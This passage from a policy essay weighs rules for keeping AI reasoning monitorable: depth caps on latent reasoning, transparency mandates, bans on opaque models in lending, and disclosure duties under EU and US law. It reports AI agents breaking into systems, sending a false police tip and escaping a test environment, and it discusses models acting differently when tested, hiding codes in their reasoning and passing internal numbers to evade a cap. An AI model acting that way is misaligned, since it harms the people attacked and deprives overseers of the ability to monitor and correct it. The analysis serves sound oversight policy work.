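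A rule might also have to cover training. The Google experiment suggests that direct pressure on the reasoning text can teach a model to stop mentioning what it does. Other training may have the opposite effect. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning carries information about its own output, without using a monitor or human labels. This stage improved monitorability in all three models whose reasoning had become less revealing through earlier training. Those were test models, so it is unclear whether the method would work on a model like Astra.

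A regulator could instead require a minimum score on monitorability tests, which would reflect the combined effects of pretraining, architecture and later training. But the developer would have to train the model before anyone could test it, and a model that detects it is being tested may behave differently at other times. Depth is a cruder measure, but an examiner can calculate it from the design before the developer pays for training.

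Neither rule would help Ana much. A model whose depth cap allows it to write programs or prove theorems could easily rate a bank statement in a single pass. The monitorability tests mainly check for misbehaviour, and marking her down for where she shops may not count as misbehaviour by any of their standards.

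## Could an architecture rule bind frontier developers?

A legislature could cap the depth of frontier developers' models. It could also require the models to be fully transparent, bar opaque models from certain decisions, or make developers disclose how they build their models and how well people can monitor them.

The case for regulating developers has more to do with what AI agents did in 2026 than with people like Ana. O'Keefe and Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argue that AI that people can't monitor undermines accountability, and list that year's incidents. OpenAI's internal agents spent days breaking into systems at Hugging Face and at OpenAI itself. Other OpenAI agents had attacked the software service RubyGems in May. Anthropic's agents sent a false tip to a real police department, and Google's Gemini broke out of a test environment and hacked several companies.

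An investigator of such an incident needs to know whether the agent misread its instructions or set out to deceive someone, because the remedies differ. The agent's written reasoning may be the best record of this. On 2 December the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening.

But readable reasoning prevents harm only if someone reads it. Davies and Bearman (2026) report in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that OpenAI has said its monitoring system would probably have caught the Hugging Face agents if it had been running. An architecture rule wouldn't have stopped that attack, because the agents wrote down their reasoning but no monitor was checking it. A useful law would therefore have to require monitoring as well as models that people can monitor.

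### Requiring every frontier model to be transparent

The strictest rule would amount to a ban on frontier AI until someone invents a better design. It would forbid every frontier model now on sale. Steerling-8B is far less capable than those models, and weight-sparse models would cost far too much at that scale. A legislature that wanted such a ban could enforce it more easily by limiting the computing power used in training, since officials can measure computing power but would have to argue about how readable a model is.

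Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, warned in the GPT-4 era that rules expecting perfect explanations of neural networks would probably age badly. In his essay *On AI "Black Boxes"*, he points out that training searches for whatever works, without favouring solutions people can understand. He quotes the physicist Stephen Wolfram, who doubts that machine learning could have succeeded as it has if developers had insisted on understanding each step.

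This is a conjecture, and OpenAI's researchers have understood a few small circuits well enough to predict their mistakes. But for now, the cost of those models supports Ball's view. The objection is much weaker against the other three rules, because none of them requires anyone to explain a whole frontier model.

If the legislature worded the rule loosely, developers could comply without changing much. They could add a concept layer like Steerling-8B's and call the model interpretable, even if nearly all of the output came from the part of the signal that the concepts don't capture.

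### Keeping opaque models out of certain decisions

A law could instead bar opaque models from specific decisions, such as granting loans or setting bail. It would affect OpenAI or Google only through their customers. Ana's lender couldn't let a frontier model rate her spending stability, but it could use one to answer emails. It could also use one to design a scorecard, because people could still follow the finished card.

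This rule is the easiest to enforce because bank examiners and courts already supervise the people who make these decisions. A lender in Ohio has to obey US law even if it downloads its model from a company in Shenzhen. The rule also burdens only the uses it lists, so a legislature can leave out scan reading if a transparent model would miss too many tumours. Lenders could still try to evade the rule by feeding an opaque input into a readable scorecard, or by using a loan officer who always agrees with the model, but examiners would look for both anyway.

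However, the rule would not have applied to the incidents of 2026, because an agent that breaks into a server isn't making a sensitive decision such as whether to approve a loan. No list of such decisions would cover everything that kind of agent might do.

### Capping latent reasoning

A cap on opaque serial depth would leave today's large networks legal but stop developers from removing the text between long stretches of reasoning. Developers can still mostly avoid building the designs it would affect, so it should burden them less than a full transparency requirement, though how much less is uncertain.

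Delaney, Guest and Araujo (2025) describe a coordination problem in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Everyone might be better off if all developers kept readable reasoning, but each may fear that a rival will drop it and offer the same performance at a lower price. They use the term "monitorability tax" for the cost to a developer of preserving monitorability, compared with the benefit to society.

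Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer switching to latent reasoning would lose $1 billion a year because it would find its models' faults more slowly. Everyone else would lose $8 billion because harmful behaviour would be harder to catch. The right choice then depends on how much the switch saves.

| Yearly saving from latent reasoning | What the developer would do without a rule | Better choice for society |
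|---|---|---|
| $0.5 billion | Keep readable reasoning | Keep readable reasoning |
| $4 billion | Switch | Keep readable reasoning |
| $15 billion | Switch | Switch |

A cap helps only in the middle row. In the first row the developer has its own reasons to keep the text, and in the third the cap costs more than its protection is worth. The table slightly understates the cap's value because it counts the whole saving as a gain to society. Some of that saving may be business taken from rivals, which benefits the developer but no one else.

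Delaney and colleagues consider voluntary agreements, domestic law and international agreements, and say the size of the tax determines which is needed. If the tax is small, a few companies might keep a voluntary agreement. If it is larger, they will be tempted to break the agreement, and if foreign rivals can avoid the tax, a domestic law may not be enough either.

Nobody has published a good estimate of this tax. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* uses the same phrase for something narrower. It found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computing power to run. Both models write out their reasoning, so the result doesn't measure what a developer would give up by avoiding latent reasoning.

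The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, published an issue brief on chain-of-thought monitoring in January 2026. The Forum recommended that developers should, "all else equal", prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long chains of steps. This preference would last until researchers can read a model's internal numbers about as well as they can now read its text. The brief adds that other considerations may override its recommendations.

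That wording commits the companies to very little. All else isn't equal with latent reasoning, which is tempting because it could provide more capability for the same money. The brief suggests that developers might give up a slight gain in capability if it would make the reasoning much harder to read, but doesn't say what they should do about a large gain.

Developers could also avoid a cap more easily than it seems. Suppose the law allows a depth of 200 layers, and a developer runs ten models of 100 layers each. If each model passes its internal numbers to the next, the group can reason through 1,000 layers without writing any text, even though every model complies. Regulators could instead measure the whole group as one system. But Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) warns that agents could share parts of their stored internal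 numbers in ways that allow worrying communication and barely increase the measured depth.

The Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger would rather test whether oversight works than restrict architectures. This has the advantage of allowing new designs that people can monitor by other means. But once the developer has paid for the model, everyone involved has a reason to read an unclear result favourably, and changing the architecture means training the model again.

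A legislature could combine the two. The cap would apply by default, and a developer could exceed it after showing that monitoring works as well as before. Davies and Bearman report a similar proposal by Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, who want developers to show that any move away from written reasoning doesn't make a model harder to monitor. Rudin's rule for lending works the same way. The exception would be hard to use at first, because the developer would need evidence from a model it wasn't yet allowed to build at full size. It could start with small versions, but these might be easier to monitor than large ones.

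### Requiring disclosure

Disclosure forbids nothing, so it is the cheapest of the four rules and the one developers are least likely to fight. Davies and Bearman propose that frontier developers report on five things:

- access for qualified outsiders to the model's full written reasoning, and to relevant details of its architecture
- how easily people can read the reasoning, on a scale from 0 to 4
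- whether the reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer
- how much harmful behaviour the monitoring system misses
- how much better a monitor does with the reasoning than with the model's actions alone

No single test covers the third item. To check for hidden codes, for example, a researcher can reword the reasoning without changing its meaning and see whether the model does worse. If it does, the exact wording carried information that a reader couldn't see. But this test wouldn't catch a model whose answer was fixed before it generated the reasoning to justify it.

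The version presented in July 2026 included a request for access to the reasoning but no item on architecture. The new version adds one because a model can keep writing text it no longer needs, and a regulator who saw only the text might conclude that nothing had changed.

Davies and Bearman also checked what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October. All three fully reported the last item, the benefit of reading the reasoning. Each earned only a partial mark on the other four, which could mean that it had tested a single kind of task or released summaries instead of data. Davies and Bearman conclude that companies can feasibly report the full set, since they have reported something on every item. That seems right, but the partial marks show that a company can report something on an item while testing or disclosing little.

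They don't prescribe particular tests, partly to make the scores harder to game. But each company can then choose a test that suits its model, which makes the results hard to compare. A law could let an outside auditor choose the tests and change them from time to time, so that developers couldn't prepare for them.

Redwood Research wants companies to disclose more information, and to do so earlier. Companies would publish the range of opaque serial depth across all their general-purpose models that are at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, including unreleased research prototypes. They could give each depth as a multiple of a published model's, so the public would learn that a prototype is, say, 40 times as deep without learning how it works. They would also publish a policy on how they trade performance against monitorability, and reveal roughly how much of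 their research goes into designs that could hide reasoning. Early warnings are more useful because abandoning a prototype costs a company much less than abandoning a finished product.

Outsiders could check these reports without seeing the architecture. Redwood Research thinks it could be enough to interview employees and give staff a way to report false statements. To deceive the auditors, a company would have to persuade many engineers to lie or keep them from knowing what their colleagues were building. A company that already separates its teams for security could keep them from knowing, so auditors would need to choose the interviewees themselves.

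Disclosure has some drawbacks. Rivals could use a model's written reasoning to train their own models. Anthropic has also said that information about architectures carries a high risk of accidental leaks, though it would generally try to share it with outside evaluators if it was highly relevant to a risk assessment. Controlled access has some precedent. Companies gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, the raw reasoning of internal models for a risk assessment in early 2026, and OpenAI's system card for Astra includes a monitorability evaluation by AISI.

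Publishing all the reasoning would be a mistake. The Frontier Model Forum's brief warns that developers would feel pressure to make the text presentable. Davies and Bearman avoid this problem by limiting access to governments, accredited researchers and similar outsiders.

Disclosure's main weakness is that a company can report bad news and carry on, as OpenAI did with Astra. Davies and Bearman accept that reputation may not be enough. Still, without OpenAI's disclosure, the public would have known only what a news site had heard about the architecture, and lawmakers would have had little to act on.

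### What the EU can already do

The EU already has much of what it needs to require disclosure. Its code of practice gives developers of general-purpose models a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Constantin reports that, under the code, developers also file the monitorability reports requested by the 2025 position paper with the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act's duties also apply to companies that don't sign.

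Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and request corrective measures, according to Martino Lena (2026) in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*. Those measures can include withdrawing a model from the EU market. The Office has no list of forbidden architectures, so to stop a model that reasoned in internal numbers, it would have to argue that the specific model posed a serious risk that its developer hadn't dealt with.

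Martino Lena complains that developers still partly define the terms the Office has to enforce, and needn't explain choices such as when they stopped testing. A company could therefore file a monitorability score without saying what score would have made it delay the release. Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside the companies. These teams could check a depth figure against the actual design, which an official in Brussels can't do from a report.

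### What American governments can do

The US government has shown that it can stop a frontier model without a new law. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which didn't return until 1 July. An October analysis in Lawfare described the administration's approach as licensing in practice. But export controls are a poor basis for an architecture rule, because they let the government block a model without specifying in advance what developers may build.

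In September three senators, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, discussed a more permanent measure, a bill that would have required developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government could have blocked a release, subject to a challenge in federal court, and that the bill would have overridden state AI laws. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the commerce secretary could have demanded proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps and sent officials to test its products. President Trump said existing powers were sufficient, which Reuters took as a hint that he wouldn't sign such a bill.

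The talks had stalled by the end of the month (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Four other senators had meanwhile introduced a narrower bill that would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure requirements (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). Campaigners wanted more, and argued in a joint letter to the Senate that voluntary transparency would keep falling short without binding federal standards and mandatory independent audits (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026).

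Three stronger bills were under consideration by early December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain that the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before every release. None would override stronger state laws.

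These bills share an outcome standard, relying on evaluations instead of prescribing a design. But a regulator that can refuse approval may not need an architecture clause. It could tell developers that it will ask harder questions about any model that reasons at length without text. State insurance regulators' questions similarly made readable pricing formulas the safer choice. The regulator could also start from what developers say about their own safety. OpenAI calls monitorability "a core pillar" of its safety cases, its arguments that a system is safe enough to use. The regulator could ask what OpenAI will rely on instead if monitorability weakens.

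Without waiting for Congress, the White House's AI task force, the SI Force, has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, Hashim and colleagues report. If their instructions covered architecture, those auditors could collect the depth figures that Redwood Research wants.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, and a report when they release a new frontier model. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, and the law protects employees who report such dangers. SB 53 doesn't prescribe an architecture or a monitorability test, but California could add a depth figure to the reports it already requires.

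### Foreign rivals, open weights and secret models

The hardest models to regulate are those built abroad, those anyone can download, and those a company never releases. Developers also change their designs quickly, which disrupts some rules more than others.

| Rule | Foreign and downloadable models | Secret internal models | Rapid design change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transparency | Foreign companies carry on, and existing copies stay in use | Covered only if the law applies to training | Regulators must judge each new design |
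| Ban for named decisions | Covered whenever a local lender or court uses one | Not covered | Little effect |
| Cap on latent reasoning | Published designs are easy to measure but impossible to recall | Covered only if the law applies to training | Developers can move to designs the measure misses |
| Disclosure | Closed foreign companies can refuse | Covered under Redwood Research's proposal | Auditors can replace outdated tests |

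A licence that applies only on release would leave a large gap because it wouldn't cover internal systems, such as the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The EU's AI Act has a similar limit because it mainly covers models that a company places on the market. A cap or a disclosure duty should therefore start when a developer begins training a large model, or at the latest when its own staff start using it.

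A depth cap would be hard to enforce on downloadable models, even though anyone can work out their depth from the published design. A user could take a compliant model over the cap by making some of its layers repeat and training it further. No regulator could find everyone who did this on private computers. Regulators would have to concentrate on large companies that rent out computing power or sell access to models, and accept that some small users would ignore the law.

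Foreign developers are the more serious problem if latent reasoning turns out to be a large improvement. The EU can make market access conditional on compliance, as it does now, but that doesn't control what a foreign company uses in its own country. A country that wanted all frontier developers to keep readable reasoning would need an international agreement and a way to check that other countries were complying.

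Most ideas for checking such agreements deal with chips and computing power. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, whose methods include satellite surveillance. A satellite may be able to detect a data centre by its heat, but it can't show whether the model inside writes a token after every pass or feeds its internal numbers back to the bottom layer, because the same chips can do either. To enforce a cap on latent reasoning, inspectors would have to know what the chips are computing, which would reveal much more about a company's secrets than counting its chips would.

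*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, shows how demanding this would be. It says verification research is still at an early stage. It suggests that, until the technology matures, checking how chips are used would probably require inspectors permanently on site, and chips at sites without inspectors would have to stay switched off. It proposes lighter checks for sensitive sites to make the agreement more acceptable, but acknowledges that other countries might think this unfair.

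*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists the verification methods that need research to start long before any agreement, and warns that it may be very difficult to build checks that a highly capable AI couldn't defeat. Delaney and colleagues likewise want governments to set up verification mechanisms now, whatever the monitorability tax turns out to be, in case a domestic or international rule becomes necessary.

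Until countries can verify each other's compliance, a national cap will last only if it costs companies little. If latent reasoning makes a model 5% cheaper to run, an American company can keep selling readable reasoning to customers who value it. If it halves the cost, foreign rivals will undercut that company, and Congress will soon hear complaints that the cap is giving those rivals the market.
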